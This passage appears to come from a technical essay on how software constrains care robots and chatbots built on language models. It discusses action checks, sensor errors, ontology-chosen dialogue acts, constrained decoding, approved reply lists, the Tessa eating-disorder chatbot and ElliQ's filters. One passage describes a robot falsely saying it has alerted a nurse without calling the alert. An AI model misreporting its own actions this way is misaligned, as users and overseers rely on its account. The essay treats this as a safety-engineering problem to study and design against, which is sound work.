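The robot had already alerted a nurse, who might arrive before the medicine did. Liu and colleagues also don't mention an arm when they describe the hardware, so presumably someone has to place the medicine on the robot and could ask what it is for. Either person might catch a mistake, but the scoring didn't require this. A more cautious robot that alerted the nurse and waited for the nurse's approval before fetching the medicine would have failed the test.

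The simplest remedy would be a list of permitted items. Liu and colleagues describe a fixed list of zones but no list of items the robot may fetch. If the list contained water, a blanket and reading glasses, and the check rejected everything else, the robot could not accept a command to fetch heart medicine. Residents who need medicine brought to them would then have to wait for staff.

### Speech that never reaches the check

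The request for heart medicine produced a command that the software could inspect, but a spoken reply need not produce one. If the woman with the blood pressure pills asks this robot whether half a pill is enough today, GPT-4o Realtime can answer "Half should be fine" without calling any tool. Talking is not one of the five actions on the list, so the robot can give dose advice even though it has no action for doing so.

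Liu and colleagues describe no check on the robot's spoken words. Their prompt has rules about navigation, unclear requests and emergencies, but none about medical advice, and such a rule would only make the advice rarer without ruling it out. The supplier, OpenAI, has its own safeguards. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) explains that classifiers monitor conversations on the company's speech service and can halt those that break its rules on harmful content. But these classifiers are also learned, and they are designed to detect harm in general. They cannot check a remark against what this woman's doctor prescribed, so a friendly one about half a pill would probably pass.

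The same page introduces a newer speech model, GPT-Realtime-2, which can say a short phrase such as "let me check that" before its main response. This makes a conversation feel more natural, but the robot may start speaking before there is a tool call to check.

A robot can also claim to have done something it hasn't. If the model tells a user "I've let the nurse know" but doesn't call the alert function, she may wait for help that isn't coming. Nothing forbidden appears in the action log. Designers can reduce the danger by having ordinary code turn on a light or play a recorded message only once the alert has gone out. Users would then have to learn to trust that signal over what the robot says.

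### Unconditional and conditional exclusions

The missing dispenser function and the heart medicine illustrate two kinds of exclusion. An exclusion is unconditional if it applies in every situation, because the robot has no such action or the code always refuses it. It is conditional if it applies only in some situations, as in "don't remind her if she has taken the dose".

*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of rule in simulated telephone services built to test speech models. The simulated bank has no tool that would require an employee to hear a customer's one-time code aloud. The paper calls such unsafe behaviour "unrepresentable rather than discouraged", because the model has no command for it. The healthcare line does have a tool for reading insurance claims, but it works only for a caller whose identity the model has verified. This second rule depends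 on what the model heard, and across the five commercial models tested, about one spoken credential in six came through incorrectly. Most such errors would probably lock out a rightful caller, which is annoying but safer than revealing a claim to a stranger.

The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let *w* be the actual situation and *s* the robot's record of it. The designers want

taken(w) ⇒ no reminder,

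but the code can only test the record, so what they can guarantee is

taken(s) ⇒ no reminder.

The second rule can be impossible to break, whatever the language model does. The first rule still fails whenever the woman has taken her pill and the record doesn't show it, because the actual situation affects the robot only through what it hears, sees or stores.

For the Cheng Kung robot, or one like it with a few additions, the exclusions sort as follows:

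| Behaviour to exclude | Kind of exclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a destination that isn't on the map | unconditional | the map and the code that checks it |
| Changing the dose in a dispenser | unconditional | the absence of any such function |
| Retrieving any medicine | unconditional, if the designers add a list of items | the list and the code that checks it |
| Navigating after a fall | conditional | the vision model noticing the fall |
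| Retrieving heart medicine after today's dose | conditional, if the designers add a medication record | that record being right |
| Saying that half a pill is enough | not excluded | the language model's habits |

Even the first row covers only the command. If the robot's estimate of its position is wrong, it may end up somewhere other than the permitted destination it accepted.

Engineers can strengthen conditional exclusions by looking ahead, as a shield does, but a shield also relies on the recorded state. Looking ahead doesn't help if that state is wrong at the start.

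### How the record goes wrong

The record can be wrong because the robot misheard a sentence, misinterpreted it, or never learned about something that happened.

Speech recognition can be less accurate for users with dementia. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on recordings of 83 older adults reading voice-assistant commands aloud. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) averaged about 0.12 for people without cognitive impairment, 0.14 for those with mild impairment and 0.32 for those with dementia. The gap was smaller with the larger version. Cohn and colleagues expect more errors in spontaneous speech, where people choose their own words.

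Real conversation seems to be harder to transcribe than read speech. When older Dutch adults talked to a chatbot designed for geriatric care, the two recognisers in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) had word error rates of 0.12 and 0.17, about three times their rates on sentences that Dutch adults read aloud.

Most of these errors are harmless. If the recogniser drops "the" from "take me to the bathroom", the robot still goes to the bathroom. But if it turns "I haven't taken it" into "I have taken it", the robot wrongly records that the woman has taken her medicine and withholds a reminder she needs. The word error rate doesn't distinguish between these errors, so a care team would have to measure separately how often the robot gets statements about medicine wrong.

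The robot can also misunderstand words it has heard correctly. "I've had my pills" could mean this morning's pills or all of today's, and a model that wrongly assumes the second will mark the evening dose as taken. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of such errors on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. Speech models completed 31–51% of the tasks with clear audio, and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. A text model completed 85%. Each task requires several correct steps in a row, so these scores aren't comparable with the Cheng Kung robot's 93%. But a medication record also builds up over many steps, and an early mistake stays in it until someone corrects it.

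Finally, the world can change without the robot's knowledge. Bhosale and colleagues list three ways in which a speech model's beliefs come apart from the facts, and each has a counterpart in care:

- The situation changes. A nurse gives the woman her pill by hand and enters it in the log an hour later.
- The user changes her mind. She asks for her pill, then decides to have breakfast first.
- The user does something other than what she said. She tells the robot "I'm taking it now", puts the pill down to answer the phone and forgets it.

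Perfect speech recognition would not prevent any of these. The robot would need to check again or have a sensor that detects the pill itself.

### Wrong reminders in a year

Sensors make mistakes too. Suppose a robot can give four medication reminders a day, each only if the record shows no dose. The woman is conscientious and always takes her pill before the reminder is due. The sensor misses 2% of the doses she takes. This percentage is an assumption, chosen to be fairly favourable to the robot. In a year, the number of wrong reminders is then

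4 × 365 × 0.02 ≈ 29.

The language model never selects a forbidden action and the check never fails, but about 29 times a year the robot still tells her to take a pill she has already taken. If she obeyed one in ten of these reminders, she would take about three double doses a year. There would be fewer wrong reminders if she usually waited to be reminded before taking her pill.

A real sensor's error rate can be much higher than 2%. In *Feasibility, acceptability, and user perspective of a next-generation wrist-worn receiver*, Nimbalkar, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested pills containing a tiny transmitter that signals a wristband from the stomach. By pill count, participants had taken 343 doses, of which the system registered 278, or 81%. At that rate, the robot in the example would give about 277 wrong reminders a year. The comparison is rough, because only 12 people contributed to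 the count, the average age in the study was 40, and the medicine was for preventing HIV. The pill count is also accurate only if every missing pill was swallowed.

Simpler devices need no electronics in the pill, but they track doses less directly. The pillbox in *Real-time electronic drug monitoring* records when someone opens it, as a stand-in for taking the medicine. If the woman opens the box but gets distracted, the record shows a dose she never took, and the robot doesn't remind her. Designers can reduce missed reminders by accepting more unnecessary ones, which could lead to a double dose, or they can do the reverse. For a drug that is dangerous in excess, they would probably prefer a missed reminder to a double dose, but for a drug that is dangerous to skip, they might choose the opposite.

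The ontology's DueDose rule helps with only part of this problem. It keeps the robot silent if the dispenser loses its connection, but it permits the reminder if a faulty sensor reports a pill in an empty compartment.

Designers can sometimes replace the conditional exclusion with an unconditional one. For example, they could remove the spoken instruction "take your pill" and have the robot play a recorded sentence instead, such as "Please look in your pillbox." The sensor would still cause 29 mistaken reminders a year, but each time the woman would open the box and find that morning's compartment empty.

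## A language model wording what the ontology has chosen

A nurse can approve a recorded sentence such as "Please look in your pillbox" before the robot enters anyone's home, because the wording never changes. But a person who hears it several times a day may soon stop listening. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of personalised health messages, describes templates as reliable but liable to tire users with repetitive phrasing. One remedy is for the ontology to keep choosing the dialogue act while a language model words it differently each time.

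When a language model words the acts that the ontology has chosen, people can no longer read in advance everything the robot might say, and a permitted act such as "reassure" can again turn into dose advice. The model may also leave out what an act is meant to convey. Given "refer to nurse", it may produce "I'm sorry, I can't advise on that" without offering to call the nurse.

### Rewording a template

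The smallest step away from templates is to have a model rephrase them. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When LLMs Can't Help* with a diet chatbot that comments on people's food diaries. When a user asked for a trend over too short a period, the template response was "sorry, I need 3 or more days for this". Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, turned this into a cheerful request to "allow at least 3 days for this". This changed the meaning from a need for more days of diary entries to an instruction to wait.

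Li and colleagues reduced such errors by adding the purpose of each message to the prompt, since it was already available from the rule-based part of the chatbot. They showed pairs of messages to 20 crowd workers, who preferred about 65% of the reworded versions. Six of the 20 reported some difference in meaning. Such differences may be acceptable in messages about calorie counts, but they would be worrying in messages about medicine.

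In a seven-week trial with 81 people, the group that received reworded messages did not differ significantly from the template group in diet, mood or use of the chatbot. The groups had fewer than 30 people each, and variety may matter more in a spoken companion than in a diet app. Still, designers shouldn't assume that more varied wording is worth the loss of control.

### An ontology that picks the topic

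The Genoa group behind the CARESSES dialogue system gave the language model more to do. In the later version by Grassi and colleagues, the OWL ontology supplies the topics and helps determine the type of sentence, such as a question or an invitation to say more. GPT-4 Turbo then writes the robot's answer in two parts, first replying to what the user has just said and then continuing the conversation on the selected topic. If the woman asks about half a pill, dose advice is more likely to appear in the first part, which responds to her question.

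The software also adds a tone to the prompt, drawn at random from a list that includes kind, teasing and alarmist. In a test with 300 scripted sentences, about one prompt in 30 specified an alarmist tone. Designers could set the probability of that tone to zero for a frail user. The software would then never request it, but GPT-4 Turbo could still sound alarmist without being told to.

The model can also do less than the prompt asks. When told to be aggressive, GPT-4 Turbo tended to be only mildly so, which Grassi and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's policy against offensive content. Most people would welcome this failure, but it has the same cause as the unwelcome ones.

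A woman with paraplegia had the robot at home for six days without a researcher present. She exchanged 1,003 turns with it and said she had developed a friendship with it. The system evidently works as a companion, but Grassi and colleagues do not report how often its sentences departed from the instructions.

### From an axiom to a control code

Two studies did measure such departures. Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice*, built a text chatbot that plays the recruiter. Their ontology fixes up to three traits of its next utterance:

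- language level, on the six-step European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery)
- emotional load, meaning whether the text is emotionally charged
- polarity, which is negative, neutral or positive

At each turn, the software first uses two learned classifiers to estimate the load and polarity of the candidate's latest message. The researchers also trained a decision tree to determine the language level from features such as average word length, then translated its rules into OWL definitions so that the reasoner can derive the level itself.

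The reasoner then places the message in classes. A message is a MaxB_UserUtterance if the candidate's highest level over the last three turns is B1 or B2. It is a PhaseTwoUtterance if it belongs to the second phase of the interview, when candidates describe their background. One axiom combines the two:

MaxB_UserUtterance and PhaseTwoUtterance SubClassOf nextCharacteristic value A2

Anything in both classes has the value A2 for the property nextCharacteristic, so the reasoner derives that the recruiter's next utterance should be at level A2. The software passes this level to the language model in a control code, a short tag placed before the text to be generated, such as "[ProficiencyLevel: A2, Polarity: positive]".

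In the companion paper *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026) write that the reasoner makes it "guaranteed that the right label will be asked at the right time". They conclude that an evaluation has to measure whether the model's text fits the label.

The guarantee holds for the request, given the facts in the ontology. No setting of the language model can make the reasoner derive C2 from an axiom that gives A2. But those facts come from measurements, and the decision tree in the companion paper assigned the correct level to only 66% of its validation texts. If errors were independent, it would get three messages in a row right about 29% of the time. Many errors would be harmless, since confusing B1 with B2 leaves a message in the same class, but others would lead the reasoner to request the wrong level.

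A label can also follow correctly from a rule that suits the user badly. One strategy in the companion paper sets the level to the highest the user has shown so far, so the conversation can never become simpler, even if an older person tires after ten minutes and needs it to.

The control code itself is just more text in the prompt. If *c* is the code, *h* the conversation so far and *θ* the model's settings, the probability of a sentence made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on is

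P(x | c, h; θ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | c, h, x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ).

Changing the label *c* changes every factor, but softmax keeps each one above zero, so every sentence remains possible under every label. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, but the model's own probabilities determine which tokens are discarded.

### Training the model to follow the code

A control code can only make the right text more likely, so Gendron and colleagues trained the model to respond to it more strongly. For the interview chatbot, they used a form of learning by reward called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The software picks an open-ended question and some trait values at random, and the model writes a group of answers. The classifiers and the ontology then measure each answer, so no one has to label conversations by hand. Answers that fit the requested values earn a higher reward, and training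 makes those that score above their group's average more likely.

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024 with eight billion parameters. The figures below show how often the measured trait matched the requested one. The guessing column assumes the software requested all values equally often.

| Trait | Guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language level | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
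| Emotional load | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Polarity | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Before training, the model matched the requested language level barely better than random guessing would, missing by an average of 1.92 levels compared with 1.94. Training reduced the average error to 1.31 levels. For emotional load, the model did no better than chance before or after training.

Polarity improved most, but that result needs some caution. Gendron and colleagues also report a correlation coefficient that corrects for chance matches, which rose only from 0.14 to 0.15. By the usual formula, 62% accuracy would give at least 0.43 if each polarity were requested equally often, so either the requests were uneven or the two figures are inconsistent. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, improved more consistently on polarity, from 0.46 to 0.57 in accuracy and from 0.20 to 0.40 in correlation.

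In the companion paper, the researchers trained seven small models to imitate example sentences, each with its label written before and after it. Accuracy on language level rose from 14–19% to 19–26%. In one sample conversation, the ontology set level A1 for the answer to "What is machine learning?" The trained model defined it as "a subset of artificial intelligence that involves the use of algorithms", and the ontology classified the answer as C2, the hardest level.

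Some of the apparent failures are measurement errors. The companion paper gives accuracies of 66% for the level classifier, 94% for load and 75% for polarity. Even a model that always wrote at the requested level would therefore score only around 0.66. The same errors affect training, because a model rewarded according to a classifier's output learns to produce whatever that classifier labels A2, which may include confusing sentences made of short words.

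### Thirty practice interviews

Three people with a background in computer science then held a total of 30 practice interviews with the chatbot, playing candidates with different levels of experience. Each interview had 12 turns and five phases: small talk, the candidate's background, a technical discussion, a debate and a conclusion. Afterwards, all three judged the load and polarity of the chatbot's utterances without seeing the requested values or the classifiers' outputs.

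The chatbot moved through the phases reliably. The number of messages determined when a phase ended, and each phase had its own instructions in ordinary language. Gendron and colleagues give examples of this rather than a count, but it is the most encouraging result for a care robot. A dialogue act such as "ask about wellbeing" is more like a phase than a polarity value, so a model would probably follow it more often than the table above suggests.

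The chatbot followed the style labels much less well, and how well depended on who was judging:

| Judge | Load, before training | Load, after | Polarity, before | Polarity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Annotator 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

After training, the classifiers found the specified emotional load in 18% of utterances, while the annotators found it in 64–77%. Gendron and colleagues think polite openings explain much of the gap. When the ontology specified a reply with no emotional load after the small talk, the chatbot began with "That's great!" and then asked about the candidate's internship. The classifier rated the whole utterance as emotionally charged, but a person would probably pay more attention to the question.

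The annotators did not always give higher scores than the classifiers, however. On polarity, both gave scores of around a third. Two of the three annotators saw an improvement after training, and two saw emotional load get worse.

The researchers attribute part of the problem to developers training language models to be pleasant, which makes the models less likely to sound neutral or critical. In care, this tendency could affect people's decisions as well as the style. A model that tends to open with encouragement might word a referral as "I'm sure it's nothing, but let's call your nurse", and a dizzy woman might decide that the call can wait.

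### Compliance in stronger models

Llama 3.1 8B can fail to follow much simpler instructions than these. In an experiment on online forums reported in *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), the model was given a policy of never intervening and still replied in 580 of 10,000 episodes. If an ontology decides that a robot should stay silent, the software should not call the model.

Its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) asked GPT-4o to write Arabic essays at levels on the same European scale. With structured prompts that included suitable vocabulary, agreement between the requested and the estimated level reached 0.99. They used a different measure from Gendron and colleagues, and an essay has more room to show a level than a spoken sentence. Even so, the weak control of language level in the interview study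 was probably due largely to the small model and the terse code.

Following several instructions at once remains harder. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks with an average of 6.8 instructions each, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope. The models met 90.6% of the individual instructions, but they met every instruction in only 53.0–76.5% of tasks, depending on the model. A care robot's prompt could easily contain that many instructions, covering the act, topic, language level, tone, length and forbidden subjects.

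Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *LIFT*. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each instruction applied to one section of a document. When the instructions applied to the whole text, no model averaged above 0.85 on any set of tasks, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.65. A ban on dose advice likewise applies to everything the robot says, although its replies are far shorter than these documents.

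Models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one instruction given at the start of a 50-turn conversation. Their average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last, but it recovered whenever a new instruction replaced the old one. This favours the ontology's method of sending a new label at every turn.

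*Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also put a level label in front of earlier turns in the conversation, so that each one served as an example. With an older Gemini model, this cut the mean squared error in language level from 1.62 to 0.82. Adding a few example conversations reduced it to 0.54, which means a typical error of about three quarters of a level.

The closest evidence from care comes from *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 older adults talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o Realtime, the model in the Cheng Kung robot. The prompts specified the steps of each session, such as recalling a memory and reflecting on it. Over 473 sessions, the assistant's main fault was leaving out required parts. It strayed from the protocol less often. A robot that puts "refer to nurse" into words may therefore be more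 likely to leave out the offer to call than to add advice about doses.

At 45 contacts a day, a model that followed an instruction 90.6% of the time would fail to follow it about four times. Most of these failures would be trivial, such as using a slightly difficult word. A ban on dose advice may also be easier to follow than a persona. A better model could make violations of the ban very rare, but not impossible.

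### Labels for style and labels for content

The three labels in the interview study restrict how the chatbot talks, not what it recommends, so a chatbot that complied with them perfectly could still give dose advice. For example, "You can take half today" is simple, emotionally uncharged and neutral, so it could match the requested value for every trait.

Engineers could add a content label, such as "dose advice: none", and train the model on it in the same way. They would need a classifier to recognise dose advice, and the model would learn to avoid whatever the classifier detects. If the classifier missed "I'd go easy on the tablets this morning", training would not penalise that sentence.

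Another option is to limit what the wording model receives. The prompts in the Genoa system contain the last five turns of the conversation, so GPT-4 Turbo would receive the woman's question about half a pill. The diet chatbot's rewording prompt needed only the approved message and its purpose. A model that receives only "ask about wellbeing, in simple language" has no question about pills to answer, though it could still bring up half a pill on its own. But it also couldn't respond to anything else the woman had said, and many designers use a language model mainly to provide such responses.

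## Restricting the words: grammars, approved replies and filters

A label such as "dose advice: none" makes a forbidden sentence less likely, but the language model can still write it. To rule the sentence out, engineers have to restrict the model's output, which they can do from the first token.

### Writing inside a grammar

Constrained decoding means generating text while blocking every token that would break a formal rule. It works like an action mask, except that the program computes a new mask for each token. The rule is often a grammar, a set of patterns that together describe every permitted text. For the act "refer to nurse", an engineer could write this one:

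- A reply is a refusal followed by an offer.
- A refusal is "I can't advise on doses." or "That's a question for your nurse."
- An offer is "Shall I call now?" or "Would you like me to call the nurse?"

The grammar permits only four replies. Each ends with an offer to call, so the model can't leave the offer out, as it might with only a prompt to follow.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how the blocking works. After each token, a program called an incremental parser reads the text so far and returns every token that could still lead to a complete permitted text. After "That's a question for", only a token that begins "your nurse" remains. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the new probability of the next token zₜ as

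q(zₜ | hₜ) = π(zₜ | hₜ) · 1[zₜ ∈ A(hₜ)] / α(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the prompt plus the text so far, π is the model's own probability for the token, and A(hₜ) is the set of tokens the parser permits. The middle term is the mask's 1 or 0 for that token. The divisor α(hₜ) is the share of probability that the model had put on the permitted tokens:

α(hₜ) = Σ π(a | hₜ), summed over every token a in A(hₜ)

As with masked acts, a blocked token gets zero whatever the model's parameters are.

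The model therefore cannot produce a reply outside the grammar, provided that the parser is correct and nothing cuts the reply short. The second condition can fail because many programs stop a model after a set number of tokens. If a grammar permits "You can take half a pill only if your doctor has told you to", an early stop could leave "You can take half a pill". The robot should wait to speak until the model has completed a reply that the grammar permits.

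In 2023 this method didn't work with services such as OpenAI's, because they didn't give customers the model's probabilities for every token. Reddy and colleagues write that commercial services now widely run constrained decoding themselves. A robot maker who uses such a service relies on a parser they can't inspect. However, the robot can easily repeat the test before it speaks, by checking whether the finished sentence fits a small grammar.

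### Permitted replies that become too common

The mask also changes how often the model gives each permitted reply, sometimes for the worse. Reddy and colleagues show a model solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 with a grammar that requires the answer in JSON, a data format with braces and named fields. The model wrote {"answer": "27"}, which is valid JSON, but 27 is the value of 2x − 1, and *x* is 14. Without the grammar, the model would probably have begun with a word like "Ok", so α was close to zero at the opening brace. The grammar made the answer worse by forcing the model to begin in a way it hardly ever would.

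Their remedy is to let the model write an unrestricted draft, then have it write a second version that follows the grammar while it can still see the draft. On a set of school maths problems, this raised a small model's share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15% to 39%. A robot could use the same method, but the draft might contain anything, so the software must have no way to send it to the loudspeaker.

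*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a similar problem. A model would otherwise continue with "great" or "huge", but the grammar contains neither word. It chooses "real", the most likely word the grammar permits, which leads it to produce "real disaster" when the right answer was "major success".

The size of the effect is easiest to see in an example that Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work through with strings of five digits, each 0 or 1. Their grammar has one restriction, which is that a string starting with 0 must continue with 0s. It therefore permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Suppose the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so that each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. If a program let the model write freely and threw away every string outside the grammar, the 17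 permitted strings would stay equally likely:

(1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17 ≈ 0.06

With the mask, however, the model starts with 0 half the time, because both digits are permitted at the first step. After a first 0, the grammar permits only 0, so the mask raises its probability from 1/2 to 1 at each of the four remaining steps. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 permitted strings has probability 1/32.

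The values of α explain the difference. As Reddy and colleagues show, masking divides the model's own probability for a permitted text by the product of all the α values along the way. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four:

(1/32) / (1/2)⁴ = 1/2

For a string that starts with 1, α is 1 throughout, so its probability doesn't change.

A robot's grammar might permit one reply beginning with "Don't", which is "Don't worry", and 16 beginning with "Shall", all offers to fetch help. With the same probabilities as in the example, a dizzy person would hear "Don't worry" half the time instead of about 6% of the time. The mask would block every forbidden reply, but it would make the least helpful permitted reply by far the most common.

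Discarding invalid texts and retrying would keep the right proportions, but it can take many attempts, and a robot has to answer within a second or so. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small extra model to estimate, for each permitted token, how likely the language model is to finish within the grammar after choosing it. In the digit example, this would move the probabilities at the first step from an even split towards 1/17 and 16/17. In their tests, the most capable versions brought the output roughly four to five times closer to the correct probabilities, by a standard measure, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking alone. The extra model only adjusts tokens that the mask already permits, so even a badly trained one can't cause a forbidden reply.

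### What a grammar can't describe

A person can confirm that the four-reply grammar excludes dose advice by reading all four replies. Designers who want livelier conversation will widen the grammar, and reading every possible reply soon becomes impractical. A grammar broad enough to permit any English sentence also permits "Half should be fine". Grammars specify which words may follow which, but "no medical advice" is a rule about what a sentence tells the listener. "Half should be fine" has the same words in the same order whether it refers to a pill or a slice of cake.

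Constrained decoding can even give a false sense of safety. Suppose an engineer requires the model to return three fields, and it produces this:

{"act": "reassure", "doseAdvice": false, "speech": "Half should be fine today."}

The output is valid because the grammar requires only that the second field be true or false, not that the value be right. An engineer who later searches the log for dose advice will find nothing.

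A grammar can still exclude some things exactly. The 2023 paper introduced grammars that a program builds for each input. A robot could use one for reminders of the form "It's time for your [medicine]", allowing only medicines that are now due to fill the gap. The model then couldn't name a medicine that isn't on the current list, though the list comes from the robot's record and may be wrong.

Blocking only certain words, such as "pill" and "half", has the same weakness as any ban on phrases. If the woman with the blood pressure pills asks, "Should I leave out the white one this morning?" the robot can still answer, "That sounds sensible," which contains neither word.

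### Choosing from approved replies

In a stricter design, the model picks the number of an approved sentence instead of writing its own, and the robot speaks that sentence, as with the loudspeaker and its 200 recordings.

Knowing every sentence isn't the same as knowing what it will mean. "Yes" looks like the safest reply anyone could approve, until the woman asks, "Should I take two?" Other short replies have the same problem:

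| Approved reply | Harmless after | Dose advice after |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | "Is it Tuesday?" | "Should I take two?" |
| "Two." | "How many letters came?" | "How many do I take?" |
| "That sounds sensible." | "I'll wear my thick coat." | "I'll leave out the white one." |
| "Wonderful!" | "My son is visiting." | "I've stopped taking my pills." |

Let *L* be the list, *u* whatever the user has just said, and *m*(*u*, *ℓ*) the meaning of reply *ℓ* as an answer to *u*. With *B* as the set of excluded meanings, the list rules out dose advice only if

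m(u, ℓ) ∉ B for every u and every ℓ in L.

Reviewers can check whether each approved reply means the same after any question, without going through every possible user utterance *u*. "I can't advise on doses" passes this test. "Yes, I'll play some music" fails because a person who has just asked about taking two tablets may stop listening after "yes", so "I'll play some music now" is better. A nurse and an engineer could check a list of 200 replies this way in a day.

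This restriction makes the robot a stilted companion, because it can't say yes, agree with anyone or congratulate anyone in a word. The test can also fail. If the woman says, "I'll take two unless you tell me not to", and the robot replies that it will play some music, she may well take two. The wording of the list can't prevent that, because she treats any reply other than an objection as permission.

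### Tessa before the change

Tessa, a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder, shows how approved replies go wrong and how a guarantee based on them can lapse. It was not a care robot, but few projects have published such a detailed record of their mistakes. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how 2,409 people used it between September 2019 and May 2020. Researchers wrote its replies in advance, for an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as healthy eating and critical comments.

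Some of the replies were harmful in context. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". When asked to name some good qualities, another user wrote about hating their appearance and having no friends, and Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" A reviewer reading only the replies would have had little reason to object, as with the widower's robot in the CARESSES trial.

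The team replaced most of the praise with neutral sentences. The new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for taking the time to think about the question. The team acknowledges that this reply doesn't challenge the plan, though it no longer praises it.

The team also used a learned component from the chatbot platform's supplier to classify comments as positive, negative or unclear, so that Tessa could choose a suitable reply. The commentary *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore not truly rule-based, and gives the reply about "great qualities" as evidence. The general point is fair, and Chan and colleagues call Tessa a hybrid. But the example doesn't fit well, because that reply seems to have been the only standard response at that point in the script. The team later added replies for different tones to fix this.

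A fixed rule misfired as well. One user wrote that negative talk about bodies was only "hurting myself". The rule matched those words, as it was written to do, and triggered a crisis check in which Tessa asked about thoughts of suicide. The user said no, but the exchange kept repeating itself for at least ten more lines, and the user left for good. The team kept the rule on because it might catch a real crisis. That seems right, since asking about suicide needlessly does less harm than failing to ask when someone is at risk.

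After many corrections, the reviewers read another 26,305 lines of user comments from 10 March 2020 onwards and found only a few minor errors. That is encouraging, but each reviewer covered 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less, or under two seconds per line. They would have noticed praise for starving but might have missed a subtler mistake. Nobody measured whether the reviewers agreed.

### Tessa after the change

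In spring 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, was closing its telephone helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried it. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice is common in diet programmes but can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

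Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had upgraded the system in 2022 with a question-and-answer feature that used a generative model to compose new replies. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told Michigan Public that the change was part of NEDA's contract, but Liz Thompson, the head of NEDA, said the charity "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades and nobody at NEDA understood what this one did.

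They also disagree about an earlier incident. In October 2022, another expert reported that Tessa had recommended "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. Rauws said this advice came from the prewritten script. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that the team had written it. An approved list doesn't guarantee much if the people responsible for it can't agree on whether a sentence was on it.

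Fitzsimmons-Craft said of the original design that "it couldn't go off the rails". This was correct in the sense that Tessa could not produce new sentences. The tested version could praise the wrong thing, but it had no sentence recommending a calorie deficit, and no setting of its learned component could have produced one. The definition of "impossible by construction" allows the learned settings *θ* to vary but keeps the function *f* fixed. Cass changed *f*, so the guarantee for the version researchers had tested did not apply to the one NEDA was promoting under the same name.

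Companion robots receive this kind of upgrade too. In January 2024, Dor Skuler, the head of ElliQ's maker, announced software that used a language model to let users discuss "a virtually infinite number of topics". Every existing device would get it, possibly within weeks (Skuler, 2024, *New Year, New ElliQ!*). Unlike the change to Tessa, this one was public, and the announcement described new safeguards. But anyone who had verified how the older, more scripted ElliQ behaved would have needed to check it again.

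A robot maker can make such a lapse easier to notice. Reviewers could sign a digital fingerprint of the approved list and the code that reads it, and the robot could block generated speech, or all speech, if the fingerprint no longer matched. The buyer's contract could require a new review before any update that adds generated speech.

Eating disorder chatbots with prewritten replies remain in use. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction among people who used one outside a controlled trial, though a satisfaction survey is a poor way to find rare harmful replies.

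### The three layers in ElliQ

Makers who want free conversation usually let the model write and then check the result with a filter, a program that the companies often call a "guardrail". ElliQ combines filters with scripted speech. Skuler describes an "orchestration engine" that decides from moment to moment whether the robot should act, follow a script or hold a generated conversation. Oitzman and Demaitre list three layers of protection reported by the maker. The first is filtering by the suppliers of the language models. The second is the maker's own "ethics model", which intercepts medical advice, checks for sensitive subjects such as a mental-health crisis, and can supply scripted text that lawyers have approved. The third is a set of hard-coded rules that keep ElliQ supportive and clear about being an AI.

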